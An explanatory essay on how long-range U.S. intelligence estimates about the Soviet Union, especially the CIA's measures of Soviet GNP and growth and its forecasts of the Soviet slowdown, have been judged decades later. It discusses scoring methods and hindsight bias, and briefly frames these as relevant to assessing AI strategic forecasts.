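# Long-range national intelligence estimates judged decades later, and what such reviews can show about AI strategic assessments

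## What is a long-range intelligence estimate, and how can it be judged decades later?

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal written judgment on a foreign question. The U.S. intelligence agencies agree on it, or record their disagreement, before it goes to the president and other senior officials. They have written NIEs since 1950. Many look only months ahead, but long-range estimates look ahead five years or more. These dealt mainly with the Soviet Union, including how fast its economy would grow, how many nuclear missiles it would build and what its leaders wanted. Since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the CIA has released hundreds of the old estimates, and economists, historians and former intelligence officers have compared them with what scholars now believe happened. Such a comparison is a retrospective review. AI systems can also write strategic assessments, and the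 same method may soon help people judge how far to trust these assessments.

### How the agencies wrote an estimate

Harold Ford, a former acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council, writes in *Estimative Intelligence* (1993) that Pearl Harbor gave the United States the motive to build an estimating system and the Korean War prompted it to do so. In his account, the work began badly. On 12 October 1950 the CIA advised President Truman that, unless the Soviet Union chose global war, full-scale Chinese intervention in Korea was "not probable in 1950". On 8 November the first NIE on Korea estimated that 30,000 to 40,000 Chinese troops were already in the North. On 20 November Walter Bedell Smith, the new Director of Central Intelligence (the official who headed the CIA and, in title, the intelligence agencies as a whole), set up an Office of National Estimates. Some 30 Chinese divisions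 attacked five days later.

In *Intentions and Capabilities*, the CIA historian Donald Steury (1996) describes how the office worked. A Board of National Estimates, made up of 10 to 15 senior people, many of them academics, asked each agency for a contribution in its own field and wrote a draft from the replies. Officers from the agencies then reviewed the draft in a series of meetings, where they settled most minor disputes and a surprising share of the major ones. When they could not agree, the main text gave the Director's view, and the dissenting agency explained its objection in a footnote or sometimes in the text, usually under its chief's title. The heads of the agencies, sitting as the US Intelligence Board, approved the result, though by statute the estimate belonged to the Director alone. Directors used that authority to very different degrees. Stansfield Turner, for example, personally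 wrote the key judgments of the 1979 and 1980 estimates on Soviet strategic forces.

The office lost standing in the 1960s, after its analysts judged that the Soviet Union was probably not placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. In 1973 Director William Colby replaced it with about a dozen National Intelligence Officers, each an expert on a region or subject, who borrowed drafters from the agencies. The agencies now took part from the first draft, whereas before they had commented on a draft the Board had already written. The National Intelligence Council brought these officers together in 1979 (Steury's date; Ford gives the start of 1980), after President Carter had complained about the quality of political intelligence on Iran and elsewhere. Estimates from the 1950s to the 1980s therefore came from three successive organisations, and a reviewer who finds that accuracy rose or fell has to check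 which organisation wrote each estimate.

Officials numbered the Soviet estimates by subject, with 11 for the Soviet Union, 11-5 for its economy, and 11-8 for its intercontinental attack forces. The titles in the CIA's 1996 catalogue, *Listing of Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union*, show how far ahead the analysts looked. An estimate from August 1955 covers Soviet attack capabilities in 1965, one from April 1960 covers 1965 to 1970, and one from November 1974 runs through 1985. The limit was about ten or eleven years. The National Intelligence Council's later *Global Trends* reports, which are public, look 15 to 20 years ahead.

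From the mid-1960s, the agencies assessed Soviet strategic forces almost every year, so a reviewer can follow one question through a long stretch of the Cold War. But if analysts carried the same mistaken assumption from year to year, ten wrong estimates are closer to one error than to ten separate errors.

### Facts, projections and explanations

Later evidence can settle some statements in a single NIE much more fully than others. Three sentences from an imaginary 1970 estimate on a rival state show the difference.

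The statement "The state has 300 long-range missiles in place" is about a present fact hidden from the analysts. Somebody in the rival state knew the number when the analysts wrote, and an archive or a treaty inspection may reveal it later. People may still disagree about what to count, such as spare missiles or launchers under repair, but these disagreements are usually small.

"In 1980 it will have 900" is a projection. After 1980, a reviewer can compare the figure with the state's actual force, but a miss does not by itself show poor judgment. The state may have signed a treaty with the United States in 1975, or built more missiles in response to an American programme. Ford points out that American moves are part of the situation being estimated, and that estimators often do not know about the most sensitive ones. An estimate may even contribute to its own error, since NIEs informed decisions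 about which weapons the United States should buy.

The statement "It is building them because its leaders believe they could win a nuclear war" is an explanation, and a count of 900 missiles in 1980 would not confirm it. The country could also have built the same force because its leaders feared an American attack, or because generals who each wanted a share of the budget struck a bargain. Minutes and memoirs help, but leaders disagree with one another and tell different audiences different things. Archives can make an explanation much less plausible and still not settle whether it is true.

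In practice, the three are hard to separate. Analysts who think a rival wants to be able to win a war tend to project more missiles than analysts who think it wants only to deter one. If the higher projection comes true, its supporters will claim that their explanation was also right, but an accurate projection doesn't prove the explanation behind it. Kay Oliver, then the CIA's chief historian, drew part of this distinction in the foreword to Steury's volume, saying that the evidence on current Soviet forces was more solid, while projection was "inherently a taller order".

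### The steps of a retrospective review

Ford reviews the Office of National Estimates informally. He judges its "batting average" to have been fairly good on a number of key issues and names seven subjects on which it did well, including the split between Moscow and Beijing. Elsewhere he lists four serious misses from the 1960s and early 1970s. He does not say how many judgments the office made in all, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from these examples.

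In a formal review, the reviewer first chooses which estimates to judge, and should do so before looking at how they turned out. A reviewer who picks famous estimates will mostly get failures, because estimates usually become famous by failing. The reviewer next extracts the claims, either from the 10 to 12 pages of key judgments or from the 200 to 300 pages that supported them by the later 1970s. Dissenting footnotes make scoring harder, because if the Air Force dissented and was right, the Director's text was wrong, but a policymaker who read the whole document had seen the right answer. Steury holds that the footnotes were as much a part of the agencies' final judgment as the main text. A reviewer who scores only the main text should state that the review measures the Director's position.

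Vague wording also makes estimates hard to judge. When the CIA called Chinese intervention "not probable", it may have meant a 10% chance or a 40% chance. Because China did intervene, the 10% forecast would deserve a lower score.

The reviewer then needs a source for the actual outcome, preferably one that the estimators did not produce. A 1985 CIA count of the missiles a state had in 1980 will rest on better evidence than a 1970 projection, but it may share some of the projection's assumptions. Next, the reviewer applies a standard of success. A projection might count as right if the true figure fell inside the stated range, or only if the true figure came within 10% of the midpoint. The first rule rewards analysts for giving wide ranges.

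How well the estimates did depends on the standard used to judge them. Ford quotes Senator Frank Church, who led the Senate's investigation of the CIA, as saying in 1975 that the NIEs had given advance notice of every important new Soviet weapons system to appear in 25 years. By that standard the analysts did extremely well. But the standard ignores weapons that analysts forecast and the Soviet Union never built, so an agency that forecast every conceivable weapon would do just as well.

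When forecasts include probabilities, reviewers use two measures to guard against this. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose three analysts each consider the same 20 weapons that a state might deploy within ten years, and the state deploys ten of them.

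- Analyst A gives every weapon a 50% chance. Half of them appear, so A is perfectly calibrated, but A has no discrimination at all: the weapons that the state built got the same figure as the ones it did not.
- Analyst B gives ten weapons an 80% chance and the other ten a 20% chance. Eight of the likelier group appear and two of the less likely group. B is as well calibrated as A and also tells the weapons apart.
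- Analyst C sorts the weapons exactly as B does but calls the first group certain and the second impossible. C discriminates as well as B and is badly calibrated, since "certain" events happened only 80% of the time.

The remaining step is to compare the analysts with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show skill. B leaned the right way on 16 of 20 weapons. If the rule "the state will deploy all the weapons it has already flight-tested and no others" gets 17 right, B's expertise added nothing by this measure. For missile numbers, the baseline might be "no change" or "the past trend continues". Without a baseline, reviewers can measure the errors but cannot tell whether smaller ones would have been easy to achieve.

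Such measures need many forecasts, but long-range estimates contain few that are clearly separate from one another. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, argues that no one could refute a person who put the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s at zero, 7% or 98.6%. Since no such war occurred, only an estimate of 100% is plainly wrong. Abbot Smith, a senior officer of the Office of National Estimates, also had doubts about scoring estimates.

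### Hindsight bias

The reviewer of a Soviet estimate also knows the outcome, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Fischhoff's paper, first published in 1975, is the classic demonstration. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage, which stopped short of the outcome. The rest read it with an added sentence reporting one of four outcomes: a British victory (the true outcome), a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

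Among the English-speaking students, those who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, and those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False endings also raised the estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of that outcome at 38.4%, against 21.3% among students who read no ending. Fischhoff ran the test with four stories and made 24 comparisons of this kind. In every one, the people who had read about an outcome rated it as more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

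Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group of students who believed that the British had won rated this remark 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while students who had read no ending rated it 4.28. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The average gap was still 9.2 points, so trying to be fair evidently does little to protect a reviewer from the influence of a known outcome.

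Later researchers have not always reproduced the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The size of the bias is therefore less certain than its fame suggests, and it may well differ between a student reading about an obscure war and a historian who has studied the Soviet Union for years.

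Hindsight can make that historian too generous or too harsh. After 1991, a line about slowing growth in a 1977 estimate can look like a warning of collapse, and a defender of the CIA may credit the analysts with foresight they did not have. A line about the regime's stability can look absurd, even though a careful reader in 1977 might have had good reason to accept it. The historian can reasonably revise some views, because the collapse is evidence of how weak the Soviet state had been, but should not assume that the analysts had that evidence when they wrote.

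Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, advises people who investigate past decisions to look for records from the time and, before asking who erred, to ask whether anyone on the scene could have known better. He also suggests disguising the case and sending it to judges who do not know the outcome. Almost any qualified judge would recognise the Soviet Union, so reviewers of the estimates have had to rely mainly on the records.

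### How the record became public

In February 1992 Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, publicly committed the CIA to review for release every NIE on the Soviet Union that was at least ten years old. By 1993 the agency had sent several hundred estimates to the National Archives, most of them on subjects other than strategic forces. It released 80 estimates on strategic forces in November 1994 and another 59 on conventional forces in 1996. The ten-year rule at first excluded estimates from the Gorbachev years, which are the most relevant to whether the agencies foresaw the Soviet collapse.

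Gates had a stake in the result. In the preface to a later collection of CIA documents, he wrote that he had always thought the assessments themselves were the best defence of the agencies' work on the Soviet Union. He judged that the CIA had "performed admirably", but added that others disagree. That belief gave him a reason to release the record, and his successors at the agency still decide what to cut from it.

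Most of the released pages have deletions. Brian Latell, who directed the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, assured readers in 1996 that no deletion served to hide a judgment that had proved wrong, and that almost all the estimates kept their meaning. Outsiders cannot check this without the missing text. Some whole volumes are also missing. For the November 1974 estimate on Soviet forces through 1985, the 1996 catalogue lists 43 pages from the first of three volumes. By Steury's account of the format, the other two contained the detailed discussion and technical annexes, so a reader of the released pages could learn what the analysts concluded more easily than why.

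Published collections leave out still more of the record. Steury's volume contains 41 estimates that the editors chose as typical of the analysts' thinking. To save space, they often printed only the summary or key judgments with extracts. Oliver notes that the extracts focus more on the future, whereas the full estimates held a great mass of data on current forces. A reviewer who used only that volume would see too much forecasting, which was the analysts' hardest task, and too little description of current forces, where their evidence was strongest.

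## Did the CIA overstate the size and growth of the Soviet economy?

In May 1991 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked in the *New York Times* whether the United States still needed the CIA. He wrote that the intelligence agencies had misinformed presidents for 30 years about the size and growth of the Soviet economy, and that experts had thought it roughly three times as large as it turned out to be. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) describes how columnists and some scholars came to repeat the charge as established fact. Later comparisons suggest that the CIA probably did overstate the size of the Soviet economy relative to the American one, but by roughly a sixth to a third, far less than the 200% Moynihan's charge implies. The CIA's growth estimates have held up better, although economists still dispute the rival estimates that might be used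 to check them.

A reviewer of the CIA's figures has to compare one estimate with another, because no archive holds a definitive figure for the size or growth of the Soviet economy, as one might for the number of missiles. Economists have to construct gross national product (GNP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and for most of the Cold War Soviet statisticians constructed a different total, called net material product. It covered goods and only a few services, and left out depreciation, the wearing-out of machines and buildings. In a 1982 study for Congress, the CIA calculated that this measure missed about a quarter of the resources that went into Soviet production, and judged that official figures on economic activity were also biased upwards.

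### How the CIA measured Soviet output

The CIA began building its own accounts of the Soviet economy in the 1950s. James Noren, who worked on them as a CIA economist, recalls a laborious search through Soviet statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, he credits the economist Abram Bergson and his colleagues at Columbia, Harvard and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with pioneering the approach.

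Mendelowitz (1990), an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing office, described the later version of the method to a Senate committee in *Status of GAO's Review of Estimates of the Soviet Economy*. The analysts took a base year, by then 1982, and drew up accounts of household and state income and spending. This gave them total GNP in prices set by Soviet planners. They divided the total by sector, such as industry or agriculture, and by use, such as consumption or investment.

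Official prices were a poor guide to what goods cost to make, because they included heavy taxes on some goods and subsidies on others. The analysts converted them to factor cost, the cost of the labour, capital and land used in production, by removing the taxes and subsidies and replacing the planners' arbitrary profit margins with a uniform return on capital. Suppose a bottle of vodka costs 2 roubles to make and sells for 10, while a cut of meat costs 4 to make and sells for 2. One bottle adds as much to GNP as five cuts of meat at shop prices, but half as much as one cut at factor cost.

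To measure growth, the analysts estimated how fast each sector had grown since the base year and averaged the results, weighting each sector by its share of output in that year. In an invented economy, industry makes up 50% of output at factor cost, agriculture 20% and everything else 30%. If industry grows by 4%, agriculture shrinks by 5% and the rest grows by 3%, GNP grows by 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9%. But if official prices give industry 60% of output, agriculture 12% and the rest 28%, the same sector growth rates give GNP growth of 2.6%. Vladimir Treml and his colleagues at Duke University spent years reconstructing Soviet tables of what each industry bought from the others, partly to help the CIA improve its weights.

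For most sectors the analysts measured growth in physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, and for some they used values in roubles. Using physical quantities avoided some of the exaggeration in official statistics. By Noren's account, CIA analysts found that industrial output had grown by 8.6% a year in 1956–59 and 6.7% in 1960–63, while official claims were about two percentage points higher. However, physical quantities do not reflect changes in quality. A factory that makes 5% more tractors is counted as growing by 5%, even if the new tractors break down sooner, and a factory that makes the same number of better tractors is counted as not growing.

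Soviet GNP for 1989 was estimated at 745.8 billion roubles in 1982 prices, 1.4% more than in 1988. The CIA acknowledged many of the weaknesses that Mendelowitz listed for the senators. Soviet statistics were unreliable, private and illegal work was hard to count, and the growth figures for each sector could be biased in either direction.

### Why no single percentage is correct

The rouble figures could show whether the Soviet economy was growing, but to compare it with the American one, analysts needed to know how many roubles it took to buy what a dollar bought. The exchange rate didn't show this, because the Soviet state set it rather than the market. The CIA instead compared the prices of similar goods in the two countries. It also bought Soviet goods and asked American manufacturers of similar products to appraise them.

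Even with perfect price data, this comparison gives two answers. The following invented economies produce only steel and clothing.

| | American output | Soviet output | American price | Soviet price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 100 units | 90 units | $3 | 1 rouble |
| Clothing | 100 units | 30 units | $1 | 5 roubles |
| Total in dollars | $400 | $300 | | |
| Total in roubles | 600 | 240 | | |

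In the example, Soviet output is 75% of American output when both are valued in dollars and 40% when both are valued in roubles. Both figures are correct. They differ because the Soviet Union makes almost as much steel as the United States but much less clothing. Steel is expensive in America, so American prices give it the most weight, while Soviet prices give the most weight to clothing.

When the CIA published a single number, it usually used the geometric mean, the square root of the two ratios multiplied together. Here that is √(0.40 × 0.75), or about 55%. Statisticians often do this in international comparisons, but neither set of prices in the example gives 55%, and the mean doesn't measure what either ratio measures. As Noren explains, the dollar ratio roughly indicates the two countries' relative ability to produce the Soviet mix of goods, and the rouble ratio their relative ability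 to produce the American mix.

In a comparison that the CIA gave Congress in 1959, Soviet GNP in 1955 was 26.8% of American GNP when both were valued in roubles and 53.4% when both were valued in dollars, with a geometric mean of 37.8%. For consumption alone, the figures were 20.8% and 39.0%. Someone could therefore use the dollar figure to alarm Congress or the rouble figure, about half as large, to reassure it, without misstating Soviet production.

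Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who examined it in a 1951 study of machinery. It also changes growth rates, which come out higher at the first year's prices than at the last year's. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov 1999) repeats his example. Between 1899 and 1939, American machinery output rose more than fifteenfold at 1899 prices but only doubled at 1939 prices, because the machines whose output grew fastest had also become much cheaper. Gerschenkron saw "nothing meaningful, let alone 'ideal'" in averaging such results.

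Differences in quality were a further problem, because treating a Soviet refrigerator as equal to a better American one made Soviet output look too large. The price ratios also did not capture that American shoppers had more choice and could usually find what they wanted. The CIA made some rough corrections and warned in its comparison papers that its ratios "trace the upper bound". Unrecorded private production biased the comparison the other way. Noren thinks realistic corrections would not bring a ratio of 50% below 40%.

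The ratios also changed when the analysts changed their price samples. In 1966 they lowered the Soviet share to allow for poorer goods and less productive health workers and teachers. In 1979, with a wider sample, they put Soviet GNP in 1976 at 60% of the American figure. By 1984 they had lowered their estimate of Soviet consumption, and they put Soviet GNP in 1983 at 55% of the American figure.

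The CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987 put output per person $100 higher in East Germany than in West Germany because it mixed two methods. One analyst had converted the East German figure using purchasing power ratios, while another had converted the West German figure at the market exchange rate of 1985, when the dollar was unusually strong. Another CIA handbook from the same year used one method for both countries and put West Germany 32% ahead.

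### The case for much lower figures

Many of the CIA's critics based their objections on what they could see in the Soviet Union. Anders Åslund, a Swedish economist, doubted the CIA's finding that Soviet GNP had grown by nearly 2% a year between 1980 and 1985. If that were roughly right, he argued, there would be little need for economic reform and Mikhail Gorbachev's urgency would make no sense. Herbert Meyer, an assistant to CIA director William Casey, said that shortages of food and other goods were getting worse, and that an economy in that condition could not be growing as fast as the CIA claimed.

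Igor Birman, an economist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union, complained in 1985 that people in the West had begun to discuss problems in the Soviet economy only in 1981 or 1982. The historian Martin Malia later argued that mainstream economists had wrongly dismissed the gloomier émigrés, and so had given other scholars far too favourable a picture of Soviet life. Whether the analysts warned of the decline is a separate question from whether they measured the economy correctly, but Birman's complaint also bears on measurement, because people who had worked inside Soviet institutions knew how managers filled in their reports.

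Charles Wolf, a RAND economist, made perhaps the most precise case that the CIA overstated the Soviet economy when he commented on Noren's history. He put Soviet GNP at no more than 30% of American GNP, against the CIA's figure of around 50%, and thought that analysts had persistently overestimated growth by "at least a couple of percentage points". In his view, they had paid too little attention to the poor quality of Soviet manufactures and to the damage that the political system did to morale, enterprise and the work ethic. He gave the CIA a "Strong C" for accuracy, but a "Strong B" for scholarship and an A-minus for its effect on policy.

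The usual answer to Åslund and Meyer is that GNP does not measure how well people live. If a factory makes 1,000 pairs of shoes and 300 sit in a warehouse because nobody will wear them, all 1,000 still count as output. Soviet GNP also included tanks, half-finished buildings and large amounts of raw material that industry used wastefully. GNP can therefore grow by 2% while queues get longer.

This answer rebuts the claim that shortages disprove growth, but it does not fully address Wolf's point about quality. Shoes that nobody would buy in a market would have a low market price, and an analyst who values them like wearable shoes overstates output as well as welfare. Valuing them requires partly evidence about the shoes and partly a judgment about whose preferences should set the price. In the Soviet economy, planners' preferences often set it. An analyst who counts what planners ordered will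 get a larger economy than one who counts only what consumers would have chosen, and no one can learn from the archives which analyst is right.

### What the reviewers found

Before the Soviet Union broke up, the GAO began a review, requested by Congress, of how well the CIA had calculated Soviet GNP in roubles and as a percentage of American GNP. In July 1990 Mendelowitz told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the CIA had refused to meet his staff, hand over critiques of its method or name the outside experts who wrote them. At that stage his staff were working mainly from published material.

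Most of the recommendations in the GAO's *Soviet Economy* (1991) concerned the comparison with the United States. If the CIA continued to make that comparison, the GAO wanted it to give a range instead of a single percentage, explain how it had calculated the range, and collect new Soviet prices. The GAO also asked the agency to address the main research problems in its GNP estimates. It later closed all the recommendations as not implemented, explaining that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

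In 1991 the House intelligence committee commissioned a separate review from a panel of economists outside the government, chaired by James Millar. Berkowitz, Berliner, Gregory and colleagues (1993) published the result as *An Evaluation of the CIA's Analysis of Soviet Economic Performance, 1970-90*, and all the members took responsibility for its conclusions. The panel asked whether the CIA's analysis was professional and whether it gave policymakers what they needed. It found most of the reports up to 1988 about GNP and general economic developments "accurate, illuminating, and timely", a judgment that MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, quotes in the agency's defence.

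The same panel was much more critical of the conversion into dollars. According to Millar's later summary, it considered the dollar estimates of Soviet GNP misleading and the published averages of dollar and rouble figures meaningless. The economists also thought that the controversy might not have arisen if the CIA had not made such comparisons. Moynihan's charge about size therefore conflicts with the panel's praise less than it seems to, because the panel mainly praised the rouble accounts.

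Abraham Becker, also of RAND, reviewed the competing arguments in *Intelligence Fiasco or Reasoned Accounting?* (1994), which Trachtenberg counts among the works that mainly defend the agency. Becker later gave several reasons for the hostility to the CIA's figures. Policymakers found the comparisons hard to follow, and critics treated GNP as a measure of welfare, which no economist would. The CIA had also damaged its credibility by abruptly revising its figures for Soviet military spending. Becker conceded one of Birman's points, that American specialists had given too little weight to what émigrés told them.

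Angus Maddison, a leading authority on historical national accounts, was less connected to the American argument. In *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998), he found considerable merit in the CIA's work, particularly its growth estimates, which he called the best documented and most reasonable available. He thought that unduly harsh criticism had helped to end the work in 1991.

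Some of these reviewers were more independent than others. Trachtenberg observes that the CIA's analysts and the academics who studied the Soviet economy belonged to the same intellectual community, and the CIA had taken many of its early price ratios from RAND. If the whole field made the same mistake about quality, a panel of its members might well have missed it. The reviewers' agreement is good evidence that the CIA did competent work by the field's standards, but weaker evidence that the field was right.

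### How large the overstatement was

Comparisons with other data are a better check. In the series Maddison posted in 2009, according to Trachtenberg, the Soviet economy peaked relative to the American one around 1975, at about 45% of its size. The CIA's estimate for that year was 58%, or 29% higher. If the CIA had overstated the Soviet economy threefold, the true figure would have been about 19%.

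Dikhanov, a World Bank economist, adds two checks for later years. One uses the Soviet statistical office's estimate that Soviet GNP in 1987 was 58% of American GNP, measured in American prices. Dikhanov converted this to a geometric mean, using the gap between the two price systems in a Soviet–Austrian comparison, and got about 45.5%. The CIA's figure for 1987 was 53%, which is higher than the Soviet government's own estimate after that conversion.

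The other check is the 1990 international comparison sponsored by the United Nations, the first in which the Soviet Union took part. It put Soviet output per person at 31.6% of the American level, compared with the CIA's 42.5%. The Soviet population was about 15% larger than the American, so 31.6% per person corresponds to about 36% of total American output. A chain of comparisons through Hungary and Austria, extrapolated to 1990, gives 35% per person, or about 40% of the total.

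| Year | CIA estimate, Soviet GNP as % of American | Other estimate | CIA figure higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 58% | about 45% (Maddison's 2009 series) | 29% |
| 1987 | 53% | about 45.5% (Soviet statistical office, converted by Dikhanov) | 16% |
| 1990 | 49% | about 36% (international comparison) | 34% |
| 1990 | 49% | about 40% (chain through Hungary and Austria) | 21% |

These estimates come from different data and are all lower than the CIA's, but they have weaknesses too. Like the CIA, the statisticians of 1990 had to match Soviet goods with foreign ones. Their result differs from the chained one partly because of a decision to adjust for productivity in services. Dikhanov also thinks the CIA may have overvalued Soviet military output, on which estimates still differ widely. The table shows roughly how large the error was, and Wolf's 30% would make it considerably larger.

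If the CIA had overstated Soviet output by 30% every year, its growth rates would still have been right, so Moynihan's charges about size and growth need separate evidence. He said that the agencies had portrayed a country that was growing faster than the United States and would eventually surpass it. That fits how CIA officials talked in the late 1950s, but not the later record. By 1984 the CIA estimated that the Soviet economy had slipped from 58% of the size of the American one in 1975 to 55%.

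The growth rates are harder to verify. Dikhanov finds that the CIA's figures and the official Soviet ones both show the Soviet economy gaining about 10% on the American one between 1960 and 1987. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the CIA drew much of its information from Soviet statistics and could have absorbed some of their bias. Maddison's series is also a better check on size than on growth, because he thought highly of the CIA's growth estimates.

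Small errors matter more when growth is slow. *The CIA Vindicated*, an article in The National Interest that mostly defends the agency, gives average growth of 4.0% a year for 1966–75 and 2.2% for 1981–84. If Wolf was right that the analysts' estimates were about two percentage points too high, the economy grew by about 2% a year in the first period and hardly at all in the second. The article concedes that the CIA was "pursuing false precision" in trying to tell 2.0% growth from 2.5%.

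### Two long projections

In December 1954 the CIA completed *Long-Run Soviet Economic Growth*, a paper that looked 21 years ahead. To calculate output outside agriculture, the analysts projected how much labour and capital the Soviet Union would have and how efficiently it would use them. For agriculture, they assumed a level of output and calculated the labour and capital needed to produce it. They also assumed that the cold war and the Soviet political system would continue.

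The paper's conclusions, which Noren reprints in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance*, give a range of 4.2 to 4.8% a year for GNP growth from 1953 to 1975 and describe growth of 5% or more as unlikely. At those rates, GNP would rise from $103 billion in 1953 to between $250 billion and $290 billion in 1975. The CIA calculated in 1982 that growth had been 5.1%, which would have taken GNP to about $308 billion, about 6% above the top of the projected range. Noren's summary instead gives the projection as 4.2% or 5.2%, depending on how much the leaders set aside for consumption. That would make the higher projection remarkably accurate, but the paper's dollar figures fit the lower range in its conclusions.

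This is still a small miss over such a long period. In 1964 the CIA put Soviet growth in the 1950s at between 6 and 10% a year. For comparison, extending even the lowest of those rates to 1975 would have given about $371 billion, which is 20% too high. The top of the CIA's range for 1975 was clearly closer than that, while the bottom was about 19% too low.

However, the 5.1% is the CIA's own measurement and may share the projection's biases. If Wolf's two percentage points apply to the whole period, true growth was about 3.1% and GNP in 1975 was about $202 billion on the 1954 scale. The projection would then have been 24% to 44% too high. The test can show only that the CIA's analysts in 1954 anticipated what their successors would measure.

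The same paper put American GNP at $350 billion in 1953 and $735 billion in 1975, which implies that Soviet GNP would rise from 29% of the American level to between 34% and 39%. Even with Soviet growth of 5.1% a year, it would have reached only 42%. The CIA later estimated the 1975 figure at 58%. If the American projection was about right, most of the difference between 42% and 58% must come from how the analysts compared the two economies, and very little from growth. The 1954 paper's forecast was closer to Maddison's 45% than the CIA's later estimate was.

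Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave Congress a more alarming forecast in November 1959. He said that if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9% a year for the next decade, "as is forecast", the gap between the two economies would be dangerously narrow by 1970 unless American industrial growth sped up substantially. At those rates, Soviet industrial output would grow to between 2.2 and 2.4 times its starting level in ten years. The CIA later estimated growth in 1960–63 at 6.7% a year, a rate at which output would not quite double in a decade. Soviet industry had grown by 8.6% a year in 1956–59, so the forecast was in effect a "no change" baseline and could not have been more accurate than one.

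His warning about the gap is harder to judge, because it depended on American growth staying low. Trachtenberg notes that American growth doubled, from 2.8% a year in Eisenhower's second term to 5.7% in the four years after Kennedy took office. A 1970 CIA estimate put Soviet GNP at about 48% of American GNP in 1961 and 51% in 1969. The gain was small both because Soviet growth slowed and because American growth sped up, but only the Soviet slowdown counts against the forecast of Soviet growth.

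This difficulty doesn't affect the CIA's broader forecast, from June 1960, that Soviet output would grow by 80% in ten years, which implied growth of about 6% a year. The CIA's own figure for growth in 1961–64 was 4.6% a year.

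## Did the estimates foresee the Soviet slowdown and collapse?

In June 1960 the CIA was still forecasting rapid Soviet growth over the next decade. Less than four years later it announced that growth had slumped, and by the late 1970s its analysts were telling Congress that the decline would continue. But they began to expect the Soviet state to lose control only in 1989, and they forecast that power would pass to its republics only in the state's last months.

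People who argue over whether the CIA "missed" the Soviet collapse often treat four separate claims as one: that growth was slowing, that the economic system itself was causing the slowdown, that the system faced a political crisis, and that the state would break up. Analysts made these claims at different times and with very different degrees of confidence.

| Claim | When analysts made it | How firmly |
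|---|---|---|
| Growth was slowing | January 1964 | As a measured fact |
| The causes were structural | 1967 to 1970, and at length in July 1977 | Firmly; they called a further marked slowdown in the 1980s "almost inevitable" |
| The system faced a political crisis | From 1979 as a long-run possibility; from April 1989 as a present condition | With "could" and "in the long run" at first, then directly |
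| The state would break up | April 1989 as a danger; May 1991 as a forecast that power would shift to the republics | Conditionally, even in 1991 |

### The slowdown and its causes

In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had dropped from 6–10% a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. President Johnson sent a delegation to Europe to brief the NATO allies on the finding. Bad weather had ruined harvests in those two years, and growth later recovered, but not to the rates of the 1950s. The analysts measured the slowdown but had not foreseen how abrupt it would be. In 1966 Rush Greenslade, the CIA's leading expert on the Soviet economy, compared it to "a horse going lame" and wrote that it had surprised him.

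At first the CIA blamed much of the slowdown on military spending, which it thought had risen by about a third between 1959 and 1963. Trachtenberg explains why this argument did not last. A tank counts towards GNP just as a tractor does, so switching a factory from tractors to tanks does not reduce GNP. Military spending slows growth mainly if it leaves less for investment, and by the CIA's figures investment had risen from about 23% of GNP in the late 1950s to 27% in 1969. Meanwhile, the military share had fallen from about 13% in the mid-1950s to about 9% in the 1960s, so the economy had grown fastest when that share was highest. By 1970 a CIA analyst was calling the military explanation something of a "bugaboo". The agency later raised its estimates of the military share for every period, but they still showed a decline.

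The explanation that replaced it was that each new machine added less to Soviet output than the one before. The economy had grown mainly by adding workers and equipment. A first lathe makes a worker far more productive, but a second lathe for the same worker adds much less. By the mid-1960s planners had also used up most of the spare labour on farms and among women at home, so they could no longer count on many new workers to run the new machines.

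Investing more could not solve this for long. In an economy where machines and labour contribute equally to growth and efficiency never improves, output grows by 4.5% a year if the stock of machines grows by 8% and the workforce by 1%. If planners invest a fixed share of output, investment also grows by only 4.5%, so growth in the stock of machines gradually falls towards that rate. This slows output and investment further, until the whole economy is growing by 1%, like the workforce. Planners can delay this only by giving investment a larger share of output every year, which leaves less for consumers or the army. Abram Bergson, the Harvard economist whose methods the CIA had adopted, was cautiously optimistic about Soviet growth in 1961 because the state could set its own rate of investment. By 1966 he thought this problem was central to Soviet difficulties.

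The lasting remedy was to get more output from the same labour and capital, but those gains were shrinking. In an NIE of May 1967, the agencies reported that growth had fallen from about 6.5% a year in the late 1950s to 4.5% in the early 1960s, while annual productivity gains had fallen from 2.8% to 0.6%. That drop of 2.2 percentage points was enough to explain the whole slowdown. Economists inside and outside the CIA traced the drop partly to central planning. Planners could order a vast increase in steel production, but they could not direct a complex modern economy in detail, and their factories had little competition to make them innovate. If the economists were right, growth would keep falling unless Soviet leaders changed the system.

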